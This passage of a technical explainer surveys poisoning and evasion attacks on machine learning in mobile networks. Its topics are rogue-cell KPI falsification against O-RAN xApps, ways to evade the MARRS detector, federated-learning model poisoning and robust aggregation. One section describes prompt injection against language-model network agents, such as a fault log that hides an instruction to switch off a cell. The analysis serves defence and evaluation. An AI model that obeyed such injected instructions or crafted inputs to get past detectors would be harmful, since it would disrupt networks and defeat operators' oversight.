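4. The steering xApp compares the forecasts, applies the operator's policy, and either leaves the phone where it is or moves it.

The attacker uses the rogue cell to target the third step. The researchers sorted the forecasts into four grades, from poor to excellent. The attacker trains a model to imitate the predictor, searches for the smallest change to the cell's KPIs that would raise the cell's grade, and reports the changed values. To do this, the attacker must know which steering method the network uses.

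The predictor fits a small statistical model to recent measurements each time the steering xApp calls it, so the false KPIs briefly affect that model as well as its input. Aizikovich and colleagues still classify the attack as evasion, which seems fair because the effect should fade soon after the false reports stop.

The test connected a wireless simulator to the real controller software. The simulator moved 50 phones at random among six cells, sent their KPIs to the controller, carried out the handovers the controller ordered, and repeated the cycle. Each attack run started from the same conditions as a run without an attack.

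The attack raised the average number of phones served by the rogue cell from 4.27 to 10.61. The cell never served more than seven phones without the attack, or fewer than seven with it. The average rose by 148.5%, not the 248.5% that Aizikovich and colleagues report, because 10.61 is 248.5% *of* 4.27. Nearly all the extra phones came from one neighbouring cell, whose average fell from 14.34 to 8.21. In a second layout, which had two rogue cells, one served about 2.5 times its normal number of phones and the other 1.5 times, and the same neighbour lost half its phones.

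The neighbour's owner would clearly lose income. The harm to users is less certain, because the results give the number of phones but not their speeds. In the single-attacker run, most of the phones moved from the busiest cell to the emptiest, so some may have gained speed.

### Comparing a cell with the rest of the network

The rogue cell controls its own reports, so Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector, MARRS, that also uses data from the other cells. For each cell, an autoencoder compresses 11 series of measurements taken over a short period. The detector combines the result with the average of the other cells' compressed data, and a second autoencoder rebuilds the cell's original measurements from the combination. If the rebuilt values differ too much from the reported ones, the detector marks the report as untrusted.

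The researchers trained the autoencoders only on data without attacks. In the test, the detector classified 99.2% of reports correctly. It caught every false report (100% recall), and 95.8% of its alarms were correct (precision). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.978. A standard method for finding outliers also caught every false report, but only 52% of its alarms were correct.

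An operator should expect a much larger share of alarms to be false than the 4.2% in this test, because false reports would be much rarer in a live network. The detector missed no false reports, so all its errors, 0.8% of reports, were false alarms. Since these made up 4.2% of its alarms, about 18% of the test reports must have been false, and the detector must have flagged about 1% of the genuine ones. If one report in 1,000 were false in a live network, then among 100,000 reports the detector would flag the 100 false ones and about 1,000 genuine ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms would be wrong.

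The false alarms disappeared when the researchers flagged a cell only if most or all of the periods in a sequence looked wrong, but requiring more periods to look wrong can also let more attacks through.

It isn't clear how much comparing cells contributes, because the figures listed for a version that checked each cell alone can't all be right. They are 91.7% accuracy, 100% recall and 93.2% precision. If the detector missed nothing and 6.8% of its alarms were false, it was wrong about at most 6.8% of all reports, so its accuracy would have to be at least 93.2%.

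A more serious limitation is that the rogue cell's false measurements were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that improve the forecast and are easy for the autoencoders to rebuild, perhaps settling for two extra phones instead of six. Several rogue cells could also distort the average that the detector uses for comparison. In a six-cell network, each cell contributes a fifth of the average for every other cell.

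The researchers set the alarm threshold to give the best F1 score, which requires labelled examples of the attack that an operator wouldn't have if the attack were new. The simulated phones also moved at random, so the detector wasn't tested on a football crowd or a newly built cell, either of which could make genuine reports look unusual.

### False KPIs in six control tasks

Traffic steering is one of six near-real-time tasks for which Alimohammadi and colleagues, at the University of Surrey, ranked the damage that false KPIs could do:

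| Task | Main harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic steering | Wrong handovers and poor connections for many phones | High |
| Energy saving | Loss of coverage where cells are switched off | High |
| Service-quality optimisation | Missed targets for speed or delay | Moderate |
| Slice guarantees | Broken agreements with business customers | Moderate |
| Beam shaping with large antenna arrays | Weaker signals | Moderate |
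| Managing users' experience of particular applications | Poor performance in those applications | Low |

The ranking is a judgement based on how each task works, not a measurement. It assumes ordinary mobile services, and the researchers note that the consequences could be severe for any of the six tasks if a vital application depended on that task.

Their experiment tested how well a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network designed for sequences, could identify false records. A commercial emulator ran 50 devices and three base stations for three hours and recorded six KPIs from each device every second. For randomly chosen devices and periods, the researchers replaced the real KPIs with random values. They drew these values from a distribution based on the device's own readings, with the distribution's average and covariance multiplied by 1.2 to 1.5.

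It detected between 62% and 99% of them, doing better with larger changes and longer sequences of records. Longer sequences probably help because random values don't follow from one another as real readings do. An attacker who multiplied each real reading by 1.2 would preserve that pattern and might be harder to catch. Smaller changes probably do less damage, but the experiment can't show how much less because no control application acted on the false values.

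In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) turned the detector into a working xApp. It receives KPI reports every second, checks them, and stores the ones it accepts in a shared database. Other xApps read from this database instead of getting reports directly from the base stations. An xApp that can't wait for the check can use the raw reports, but it has no protection.

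Using sequences of ten records, the xApp detected 98–99.4% of false records and wrongly flagged 0.01–0.02% of genuine ones. Even at 0.01%, 500 phones reporting every second would cause about 180 false alarms an hour. The whole framework delayed the data by less than 8 milliseconds with 50 phones and less than 80 milliseconds with 500. If the delay keeps growing at that rate, it would reach one second, the full interval between reports, at about 6,500 phones. A convolutional network took a third as long per record but raised more false alarms.

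When the xApp finds a false record, the controller can discard it, alert the operator or, if the deviation is large, block the base station that sent it. But an attacker who altered a station's accurate reports on the E2 link might get the controller to block that station.

The framework also scans E2 messages for patterns from 100 known attacks and checks every few seconds that an xApp's code still matches a trusted copy. Neither check would catch a false throughput figure in an otherwise normal message.

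The researchers acknowledge that the KPI detector may miss slow, stealthy changes, and they tested it with the same kind of random values as before. Their emulator didn't reproduce fading or interference, which make genuine readings more erratic, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher in a live network.

### How much damage can false inputs do?

Other experiments measured the effect on service. In *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024), Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues attacked a connection-management xApp, which chooses cells for phones at the edge of coverage. They simulated five layouts, each with six cells and 50 phones, and measured the coverage rate, which is the data rate that 95% of users exceed. Without an attack, the xApp's coverage rate was 54% higher than that of a rule that connects each phone to the cell with the strongest signal.

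An attacker who could directly change the xApp's inputs cut the coverage rate by about 48%, with changes of only about 6% of each input's maximum value. The resulting rate of 0.16 Gbps was lower than the simple rule's 0.2 Gbps. An attacker who could only transmit radio interference, which made phones misjudge signal strength, cut the rate by up to 25%. Affecting 10 of the 50 phones was enough for a 15% drop.

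The attack pushed edge phones towards the same large cells. The network's total capacity hardly changed, so an operator that monitored only the total would not notice a problem.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried two defences. One trains the xApp on manipulated inputs, and the other penalises it during training when small input changes alter its decisions. Both improved the coverage rate under interference by about 15%, though only the second still worked against the strongest interference. The simple rule seemed to withstand interference well, but the researchers tested it with random noise rather than interference designed to mislead it, so the comparison favours the rule.

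Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report larger figures in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*. They attacked an xApp that allocates radio capacity to phones in three slices, in a simulation with four base stations and 40 phones. The attacker knew the whole model and could calculate small, misleading changes to the signal readings. They report that the attack reduced data rates by up to 40% and packet delivery by up to 77.74%.

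The 40% drop applies to the slice for low-latency services, where the average rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03 Mbps. Because these figures are rounded to the nearest 0.01 Mbps, the real drop could be anywhere from about 22% to 55%. For broadband, the rate fell from 3.39 to 2.36 Mbps, a drop of about 30% that rounding barely affects.

The attack cut the packet delivery rate from 82.58% to 22.26%, a severe loss of about 60 percentage points. The 77.74% figure overstates the drop because it subtracts 22.26% from 100%, as if every packet had arrived before the attack. The loss also depended on the method. A cruder attack that calculated each change in a single step left packet delivery almost unchanged, at 82.01%.

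The clearest figure for an xApp that only divides capacity between slices is still the 87% fall in download speed described earlier, though that attack relied on a backdoor.

The attackers who did the most damage in these experiments had inside knowledge of the model. The malicious application in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* lacks that knowledge, so it observes another application's inputs and decisions, trains a clone on them, and uses the clone to work out misleading inputs.

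On the near-real-time controller, an attacker has to alter inputs quickly. Calculating a change for one specific input took 1.4 seconds with one clone, so 64.5% of inputs would have passed unaltered. With a larger clone it took 4 seconds, and 87.5% would have passed unaltered. The researchers instead calculated in advance a single change that would mislead the model when added to most inputs.

They tried this on an xApp that detects jamming. With the largest change they tested, its accuracy fell to about 37%, worse than guessing between the two possible answers. In a separate test with real radio signals, the xApp failed to detect jamming correctly, so the base station kept using a fixed encoding instead of adapting to the interference. This increased errors and reduced throughput.

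The other target was an energy-saving rApp, which the researchers trained on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network. The largest change made it choose a wrong action in 90% of cases, and the specific action the attacker wanted in 69%. With the smallest change, these figures were about 7% and 1%. In an emulator, the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at peak time. Their users moved to the cell that provides basic coverage, and throughput dropped. This result supports the Surrey team's view that false data could do serious harm in energy saving.

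Two standard defences, training on manipulated examples and training a second model to have smoother decision boundaries, forced the attacker to make larger changes but did not stop the attack.

### False movements in the core network

False data can also mislead the core network's analytics function, the NWDAF. In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts which cell a phone will connect to next and how long it will stay, so that the network can prepare resources there. The 3GPP standard doesn't specify a model for this, so they built their own.

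The study also had no real movement data from operators, so it simulated 10,000 office workers' phones on the actual cell layout of Airtel, an Indian operator. After training on four days of movements, the model correctly predicted 75% of those on the fifth day. It did much worse in separate simulations of taxi drivers (45%) and street vendors (38%), who move less predictably.

The attacker clones SIM cards and places two devices with the same identity in different locations. The devices take turns connecting, so they look to the network like one phone that keeps moving back and forth. With 100 of these devices, prediction accuracy for the office workers' network fell from 75% to 40%.

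The cloned devices, which made up 1% of the phones, did not reduce accuracy for genuine subscribers. The average fell because it now included the cloned devices' false movements, which the model predicted badly. These devices move constantly, so they account for a much larger share of movements than of phones. In the researchers' data, 200 of them produced 142,560 movements, while the 10,000 office workers produced 110,811. If the model got every false movement wrong, false movements would need to make up about 47% of the total to bring the average down to 40%.

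The false movements entered only the live input in this experiment. Al Atiiq and colleagues argue, but did not test, that the real harm would come later, if the operator thought people's habits had changed and retrained the model on the new data.

The researchers found that a simple clustering method could separate false movements from genuine ones, which would let the operator remove the false ones before retraining. The method worked because the cloned devices always stayed connected for the same length of time. An attacker could vary the length, but longer stays would produce fewer false movements. The operator could also add a speed check, since varying the length wouldn't hide jumps between distant cells that no vehicle could make.

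### False instructions to a language model

A traffic-steering model takes numbers as input, so an attacker can use false measurements to cause errors but not to give the model instructions. Some designs for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, would use a language model that accepts plain-language instructions from operators and business customers. *Towards Resilient and Autonomous Networks* (2026) warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an input that looks legitimate. For example, a fault log might contain an instruction to switch off a cell. Conventional input checks may not catch the instruction because it can be valid text.

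*6G Needs Agents* (2026) lists false telemetry and prompt injection as threats to AI agents in telecom networks, and calls for security tests designed for such agents. Markovic (2026), in *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks*, describes an experiment on detecting malicious "intents" by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs. Intents are machine-readable requests that state what an operator wants, which software then turns into network policies. In the experiment, the attacker has stolen an API key, a credential that lets a program submit requests, and mixes malicious intents with routine ones.

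The researchers wrote 1,100 intents, partly with a language model's help, and tested several detectors:

- A filter based on 88 suspicious terms caught about 10% of the malicious intents.
- An earlier detector that judges requests one at a time caught roughly 50–60%.
- A detector that reads up to six consecutive requests, and had trained on labelled examples, caught 75–96% of the sequences that contained a malicious one.
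- A similar detector that had trained only on normal activity did best in three of the four timing patterns tested. It missed about a third of the sequences when malicious requests arrived at a steady pace.

Reading sequences helps because the spacing of an attacker's requests can reveal the attack. But detecting that one of six requests is malicious is easier than identifying which one, and someone still has to review the whole sequence. The higher percentages therefore overstate the improvement somewhat.

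The experiment tested only detection, not how often a language model would carry out a malicious instruction. *Enhancing Secure Intent-Based Networking with an Agentic AI* (2026) recommends strong authentication, limits on what each user may request, and records that link every intent to a verified identity. An API key alone wouldn't keep out someone who had stolen it, but limits on the key's permissions would restrict what they could do.

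### From simulators to live networks

These experiments are better evidence that the attacks can work than of how much harm they would do. The rogue cell, for instance, misled real controller software, which would have the same weakness in a live network. But the number of phones it gained depended on where the six simulated cells and 50 phones were placed. A live network may also have fixed rules that override a model's decisions, such as a ban on switching off cells at peak times.

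Both the damage and the detection rates are probably lower in practice than in these studies. Many of the attackers knew the model or could change its inputs freely, which few real attackers could do. Detection was also easier because the detectors mostly worked on data without the irregularities of real radio conditions, and the attackers weren't trying to avoid them.

An operator could measure false alarms safely by running a detector on live KPIs for a few months without letting it block anything. None of the detection experiments above did this. Measuring the damage is harder, because an operator can't deliberately disrupt its customers' service. Testbeds with real radios, like the one for the jamming detector, are probably the closest substitute.

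## Does training without pooling the data solve the problem?

Federated learning avoids the central data store that makes theft and tampering easier. Each site trains on its own data and sends only its version of the model to a server, which combines the versions. This makes a mass leak much harder, but some information still leaks. Poisoning also becomes easier in one respect, because a dishonest site can change the model directly instead of having to feed it false records.

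### How sites train one model together

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, describe the usual arrangement for a model that forecasts traffic at base stations. Training runs in rounds, each with three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every base station.
2. Each base station trains the model further on its own traffic records and returns the result, called an update.
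3. The server combines the updates into a new model.

The simplest way to combine them is to average each parameter. With *n* stations,

new θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / *n*

where θᵢ is the set of parameters from station *i*.

In *Secure Federated Learning in 5G Mobile Networks*, Isaksson and Norrman (2020) fitted the method to the 5G core. Their server is the NWDAF, the core's analytics function, and the participants are other network functions, which may sit at base stations. They weight each update by the number of records behind it:

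new θ = (*n*₁θ₁ + *n*₂θ₂ + … ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … )

A station with 9,000 records then counts nine times as much as one with 1,000.

In 3GPP's procedure, which iTecSpec's *Federated Learning among Multiple NWDAFs* reproduces, all participants are NWDAFs. One acts as the server and requests that the others, called clients, train on their local data. For example, an operator might run one NWDAF per region and keep each region's records within that region.

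### What still leaks

Isaksson and Norrman point out that someone who wants all the raw data now has to break into every site separately. But the sites still send out model updates, which depend on that data.

A very small model shows how. Suppose it forecasts a cell's load as *a* + *b* × phones, and a station takes one training step on a single record. Standard training changes each parameter in proportion to the forecast error *e*:

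change in *a* = −*r* × *e*

change in *b* = −*r* × *e* × phones

Here *r* is the step size. Anyone who sees the update can divide the change in *b* by the change in *a* to get the number of phones. If *a* rises by 0.02 and *b* by 1.2, the record had 60 phones. In a model with more inputs, the same division recovers one value per input, so an update from a single phone's record could reveal all of that phone's signal readings. The division also works on the first layer of many neural networks.

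With thousands of records, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them, so leakage is worst where a site has little data, such as a village cell at night.

Isaksson and Norrman add that the number of records a site used for training can itself be sensitive. They acknowledge that the finished model can still leak information about its training data, for instance through membership inference.

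### What a dishonest participant can do

When an operator pools its data, an attacker's false records are diluted by everyone else's, and the operator can at least inspect them. In federated learning, the server never receives the records. A participant can train correctly on false data, which is data poisoning, or skip the training and send any parameters it chooses, which researchers call model poisoning.

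A plain average offers no protection against model poisoning. Suppose nine honest stations each send a value of 2 for some parameter, and an attacker who controls the tenth wants the average to be 5. The attacker sends 32, because (9 × 2 + 32) / 10 = 5. The attacker has to guess what the others will send, but can estimate it well from the current model, since a round of honest training usually changes the model only a little.

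Weighting updates by the number of records also lets an attacker gain influence by overstating that number. If nine stations have 1,000 records each and the tenth claims to have 91,000, the tenth station's update gets 91% of the weight. The station can then send ordinary-looking parameters and still determine most of the result.

### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation combines the updates using a rule that limits the influence of abnormal ones. Suppose ten stations report one parameter. Eight are honest and send 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2, which average 2.0. The other two both send the same false value.

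| Rule | Both send 12 | Both send 1,000 | Both send 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 201.6 | 2.04 |
| Median (halfway between the fifth and sixth values) | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Trimmed mean (drop the two highest and two lowest, average the rest) | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

The median and the trimmed mean keep the error to 0.05 however extreme the false values are. But for the trimmed mean, the server needs a good estimate of the number of attackers. If it drops only one value at each end, one of the false 12s stays in and the result is about 3.3.

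The last column is less reassuring because, under the median, an attacker gets the same effect from sending 2.2 as from sending 1,000, and 2.2 looks like an honest update. An error of 0.05 may not matter in one round, but the honest stations start the next round from the shifted model. Their training reduces the error while the false updates increase it, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

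These rules also discard legitimate information. Perhaps the two stations that sent 12 are next to a stadium, where traffic really does differ. The median would still exclude their values, and the model would never learn about match days. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (2025) makes the related point that attacks on wireless networks are hard to detect because data varies so much between sites.

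Other rules look at each update as a whole. Krum measures the distance from each update to all the others and adopts the one with the smallest total. In the first column, 2.0 and 2.1 tie, so Krum would choose one of them and discard what the other nine stations learned in that round. FLTrust, a trust-scoring method, has the server train on a small clean dataset of its own and give more weight to updates that point in the same direction as the server's. This works only if the server has clean data that resemble what the stations see, so the operator still has to pool a little data.

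*EnCAgg* (2026) proposes clustering the updates when combining them. Clustering helps if false updates resemble one another more than they resemble honest ones, but it has the same difficulty with the two stadium stations.

### Fake base stations in Milan

Zhang and colleagues tested eight existing rules on mobile internet records Telecom Italia gathered in Milan. The data divide the city into 10,000 squares, about 235 metres on each side, and the researchers treated each square as the area of one base station. They picked 100 stations at random to train a forecasting model together and set the share of fake stations at 20%.

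The fake stations had no traffic records and no access to the honest stations' updates or the rule the server used. They had only the current model and an initial one. In each round, they sent a mixture of the two, exaggerated about tenfold, to move the shared model away from what it had learned.

Under the median rule, the mean absolute error (the average size of a forecasting mistake) was 0.211 without an attack, 0.229 with 5% fakes and 0.258 with 10%. With 20% fakes, it reached 100, the cap that Zhang and colleagues put on reported errors. Errors under the other seven rules, including the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust, also reached the cap. Without the exaggeration, the attack was much weaker but still more than doubled the median rule's error, to 0.501.

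Zhang and colleagues also built a defence. It examines each parameter separately, drops values more than three standard deviations from the average, and gives more weight to the remaining values that are closer to it. It kept the error at 0.211 or 0.212 against five older attacks. Against the new attack the error was 72.4, more than 340 times the normal error, and no operator could plan capacity with such a forecast. The researchers count this result in the defence's favour because the error is below 100. They also tried nine fixed cut-offs, and the best left an error of 71.3.

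The mean absolute error of 72.4 may not be right either. The paper also reports a mean squared error of 27.5, but a mean squared error can never be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which here is over 5,200. If the mean squared error is correct, the typical error grew about eighteenfold, which would still make the forecast useless.

The defence may have failed because extreme values inflate the standard deviation used to detect them. If 20% of stations send the same false number and the rest agree with each other, the false number lies exactly two standard deviations from the average, however large it is, so a limit of three standard deviations will never catch it. By this reasoning, the cruder attacks should have got past the defence too, so the software may have differed from the description.

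The median's collapse is also odd. As long as fakes are a minority, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the honest values, as it does in the ten-station example. One round can't wreck the model, so the damage must have built up over many rounds, with the honest stations training on each slightly worse version. That is possible, but a jump from 0.258 to at least 100 is very steep when the share of compromised stations only rises from 10% to 20%. At 30%, even random noise took the median to the cap. Somebody should reproduce the threshold before an operator relies on it. The experiment is better evidence for a more general point, that a rule can withstand every older attack and still fail against a new one.

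### Could a fake station enrol?

The attack assumes that an outsider's station can join the training. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that anyone can imitate a base station with open-source software or an emulator, which is easier than breaking into a real one. But a fake station that can fool a phone may not be able to get the operator's server to accept its updates. Isaksson and Norrman instead assume that every participant holds a certificate issued under the operator's control.

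3GPP's procedure for the core is closer to their assumption. 3GPP's *Authorization of NWDAF MTLF to request FL process on behalf of AnLF* (2024), a draft amendment to its security standard, sets out the steps:

1. Each NWDAF registers with the core's directory of network functions. It states whether it can act as server or client, and a client also lists the vendors it will work with.
2. The server asks the directory for suitable clients.
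3. The server requests an access token. The directory issues one only if the server's vendor is on the client's list.
4. The client verifies the token and agrees to take part, and training begins.

The draft's explicit checks all apply to the server. They protect a client from training a model for a server that has no right to its data. The draft treats the client's authorisation as "implicit", because a client can join only if the server selects it. A fake client would therefore have to get into the directory first, which rules out an outsider who has only a radio transmitter.

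3GPP's procedure doesn't rule out a stranger with stolen credentials, like the hackers who connected rogue femtocells to KT's network. An operator that issues long-lived certificates to training participants would be taking a similar risk, although reaching a network isn't the same as joining a training group. The procedure also covers only NWDAFs, so an operator that trains across base stations needs equivalent checks of its own.

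Authorisation also does not help when an attacker takes over a genuine participant. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) recognises that a function may become untrustworthy after the network authenticates it, for example because its internal data is corrupt. The study considered having the NWDAF look for misbehaving functions, but concluded that 3GPP would not specify this in that release.

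How many participants an attacker needs to compromise depends on the size of the group. Controlling 20% of a group of 100 base stations means taking over 20 of them, which would be a large operation. But if five regional NWDAFs train a model together, the attacker reaches 20% by compromising one.

Later work lets outsiders join the training group. 3GPP's *Living document for AIML_CN_SEC* (2025), a draft for Release 19, covers vertical federated learning, in which participants hold different kinds of data about the same users. For example, an operator might know a phone's signal strength while a video company knows how often the picture froze. The video company's software connects through a gateway, which checks the access tokens and can replace the operator's internal subscriber identities with external ones. These checks establish who is taking part and for which kind of analysis, but not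 whether the results a company sends are true.

The robust rules above are little help in vertical learning, because they compare stations that do the same job, and here each participant supplies a different piece of the model. If only the video company knows about frozen pictures, no other participant can supply comparable values from which to take a median.

3GPP is still working on the question of membership. Its draft study *TR 33.786* (February 2026) lists authorising the members of another group of AI services as its first key issue.

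### Results from other networks

False training data seems to do much less damage than false updates. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data, learning to recognise malicious safety messages. With no server, each vehicle averaged its model with those of vehicles within radio range, and the models spread from neighbour to neighbour.

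The attacker reversed every training label on some vehicles, which then trained as usual:

| Vehicles with reversed labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 25 of 94 | 74% |
| 47 of 94 | 66% |
| 70 of 94 | 53% |

When over a quarter of the vehicles were poisoned and plain averaging of the models was the only defence, accuracy fell by just 6 percentage points. The attacker had picked the vehicles whose own models were best, so this was close to the worst case for that number of vehicles. When half were poisoned, average accuracy was slightly below the 68% that the vehicles reached when each trained alone on clean data, so sharing models no longer helped.

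The comparison with Milan is loose because the tasks and measures differ. But it makes sense that a vehicle training normally on false labels sends an update of normal size, while a fake station can send one as large as the attacker wants.

*Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which two participants trained a detector of malicious network traffic and one participant's data was poisoned. Reversing 1% of labels cut accuracy to about 4%. A detector that is wrong 96% of the time on a yes-or-no question has learned the task almost perfectly but gives the opposite answers, and it is difficult to see how reversing 1% of labels could cause this. A second attack altered the most informative measurements in 1% of the data and left accuracy near 96%. If that result holds, an operator that monitors only accuracy would miss the attack.

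Deciding when to switch cells off is closer to the decisions an operator might hand to a model. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* tests false updates to models that learn to make this decision. One of its two attacks uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to produce convincing imitations. Its two defences are an autoencoder and knowledge distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs instead of copying its parameters. The paper reports that both defences are effective. As with the KPI detectors described earlier, an attacker who knows about the autoencoder may find updates that it accepts.

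### Hiding the updates hides the false ones too

An operator worried about leakage from updates can use secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the sum of the updates without being able to read any single one. Isaksson and Norrman's version uses masks, which are large random numbers that cancel out when the server adds up the masked updates.

Suppose stations A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret mask: 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C. In each pair, one station adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

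- A sends 2 + 50 + 20 = 72.
- B sends 3 − 50 + 70 = 23.
- C sends 4 − 20 − 70 = −86.

The server adds 72, 23 and −86 and gets 9, the correct total, but it can't learn anything useful about the stations from the three numbers. In the real protocol, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so a masked update looks completely random. Each station also multiplies its update by its record count before masking it, and masks the count separately. The server can then compute the weighted average without learning how much data any station has.

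Masking doesn't make the model less accurate, because the masks cancel exactly. The added burden is mostly communication, since every pair of stations needs a shared secret, which makes 4,950 secrets for 100 stations and 499,500 for 1,000. Stations can reuse the secrets to generate fresh masks in later rounds, so most of this communication happens early. A station that drops out halfway through a round is a problem for any scheme of this kind. If C drops out, the server gets 72 + 23 = 95 instead of 5, and has to recover C's masks or repeat the round.

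Masking the updates conflicts with robust aggregation. In the ten-station example with two false values of 12, the server learns only that the total is 40 and the mean is 4.0. It can't find the median, drop the extremes, measure distances for Krum or calculate trust scores, because these all require the individual values. If C had sent a false update of 4,000, its masked value would have looked as random as the honest one. Masking the record counts also makes it harder to catch a station that falsely claims 91,000 records, because the server could see that the total was implausible but not which station had inflated it.

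Isaksson and Norrman's scheme keeps updates confidential among participants that the operator has enrolled, but the operator still depends on every one of those participants being honest.

### Ways to get both, and what they cost

Masking within small groups is a compromise. The server might divide 100 stations into 20 groups of five, learn only each group's average, and take the median of the 20 averages. Each update is hidden among five instead of 100, and four colluding stations could work out the fifth's update from their group's average.

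The operator also loses much of the median's protection, since one false station can spoil its group's average. An attacker would need 51 of the 100 stations to form a majority without groups, but only 11 with groups of five, if each lands in a different group. If the server assigns stations at random and 10% are false, about 59% of groups will have no false stations on average (0.9⁵). If 20% are false, only about 33% will have none, and the median will usually be a spoiled average.

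**Proofs about hidden updates** use cryptography to show that a masked update meets some condition, for example that no parameter exceeds a set limit, without revealing the update. This stops a station from sending a value of 1,000 but not 2.2, which is within any reasonable limit. Each station has to compute a proof in every round, and the server has to check it, which takes longer for models with more parameters.

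**Computing the robust rule in secret** keeps the full protection of the median. Each station splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends them to two servers, which together calculate the median without either seeing the update. This requires comparing hidden numbers, which takes far more messages than adding them. The updates stay secret only if the servers don't collude, and if one operator runs both, an intruder in its systems might reach both. A single server inside protected hardware can do the same job faster, but it has the hardware weaknesses described earlier.

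**Adding noise to the updates**, as in differential privacy, limits what they reveal while leaving them visible to the server. But the noise also widens the range of honest values, which can hide a false one. If honest values range from 1 to 3 instead of 1.8 to 2.2, a false 2.9 no longer stands out.

**Watching the devices** avoids the conflict because the server doesn't need to inspect the updates. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) notes that an attacker usually has to send traffic to a device to take it over. Its method analyses each device's traffic, predicts which devices an attacker is likely to use, and removes them from the training group in advance. The model loses the data from those devices, including any that were healthy. The method would also miss a participant that was dishonest from the start, such as an outside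 company or an insider, since there would be no takeover to observe.

The right choice depends largely on who runs the server. In a single operator's network, the server and the base stations belong to the same company, which is already entitled to the raw records. Masks then protect mainly against an intruder on the server, who would learn little from an update based on thousands of records. Such an operator probably gains more from being able to inspect updates, provided it secures the server and deletes the updates after each round. When competing operators or outside companies train together, each has good reason to hide its updates from the rest and less reason to trust what the others send. They need protection against both data exposure and poisoning, so they would have to use one of the more resource-intensive combinations.

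## How can poisoned data be kept out, or its damage limited?

Keeping a false record out of the data store is easier than finding it later among millions of others. But operators can't keep out all false records, because some come from trusted equipment. They also need to check data before training, use training methods that tolerate some false data, and limit what the finished model can do.

### Signatures, write access and provenance

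Authenticating every source blocks outsiders, but not a base station that an attacker has taken over. **Least privilege** limits what a trusted source can do by giving people and programs only the access they need for their jobs. For example, a labelling contractor could add labels to its own batch of fault tickets but not edit the tickets.

*Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* notes that 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance already specify secure transport, mutual authentication and integrity checks. It finds gaps in how operators vet outside applications and models before installing them, and in how precisely they define what each may do. An operator that relies on the standards alone may therefore give an xApp more access than it needs.

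**Signing** protects records after they arrive. The operator's software computes a hash of the data, for example of each cell's records each day, and signs it with a secret key. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the new version. A ledger that only accepts additions keeps the history. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database.

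Signing the data would expose an insider who edits stored records, unless that person also controls the signing keys. It wouldn't expose a reading that was false when the operator signed it. If the operator signs only the cleaned data, someone could alter the records undetected during cleaning. Signing the records at the base station makes that tampering detectable, but cleaning creates a new version of almost every record, and the operator has to store and sign both versions.

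The NSA guidance accepts that operators may need to delete old material. One way to delete subscribers' data while keeping a permanent ledger is to store only hashes in the ledger. The operator can then delete the records and still prove which dataset it used to train a model.

**Provenance records** show where each piece of data came from, what happened to it on the way, and which models trained on it. They can't show whether a reading is true, but they make it much easier to clean up after an attack. If an operator discovers a rogue femtocell that has been sending data for a year, it can find all the data from that device and every model that needs retraining. Without these records, it might have to discard the whole year's data.

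The guidance suggests requiring outside suppliers of data and models to certify that their products are free from known compromised data. This certification is weak because it covers only known problems, so a supplier that has never looked for poisoning can honestly sign it.

### Comparing measurements of the same event

A range check rejects impossible values, such as a throughput of −2 Mbps. It won't catch a reported load of 20% in a cell whose true load is 60%, because 20% would be normal at another time of day.

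To catch falsified readings, the operator needs a second measurement from equipment the attacker doesn't control. For example, the router that feeds a base station counts much of the same traffic, and the station's electricity use rises with its load. These measurements never match exactly, so the operator has to allow some difference, and an attacker can still falsify readings within that margin.

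In the earlier two-carrier example, the model learned that load = 10 + 0.5 × phones, and the operator switched off the second carrier when the forecast was 40% or less. If the operator rejects any load record more than 5% away from the load implied by the router's count, an attacker can still lower every record by 5%, which lowers every forecast by 5%. The second carrier then stays off with up to 64 phones connected instead of 60. With 64 phones, the true load is 42%, so the remaining carrier is 84% full instead of the planned maximum of 80%. Without the check, falsifying a single record could push demand on that carrier to 120% of its capacity.

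The comparison fails if the attacker also controls the router, or if the poisoned data records real events. In the internet-backbone experiments described earlier, the attacker sent real junk traffic, which uncompromised counters would also have recorded. Some data, such as the signal strength a phone measures, has no second source, although the operator can compare the phone's report with those of other phones nearby.

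### Why outlier removal can make things worse

Outlier filters remove records that don't fit the rest. A common method is to train a model, discard the records it predicts worst, and train it again. This works well against crude poisoning but can fail when a false record strongly influences the model.

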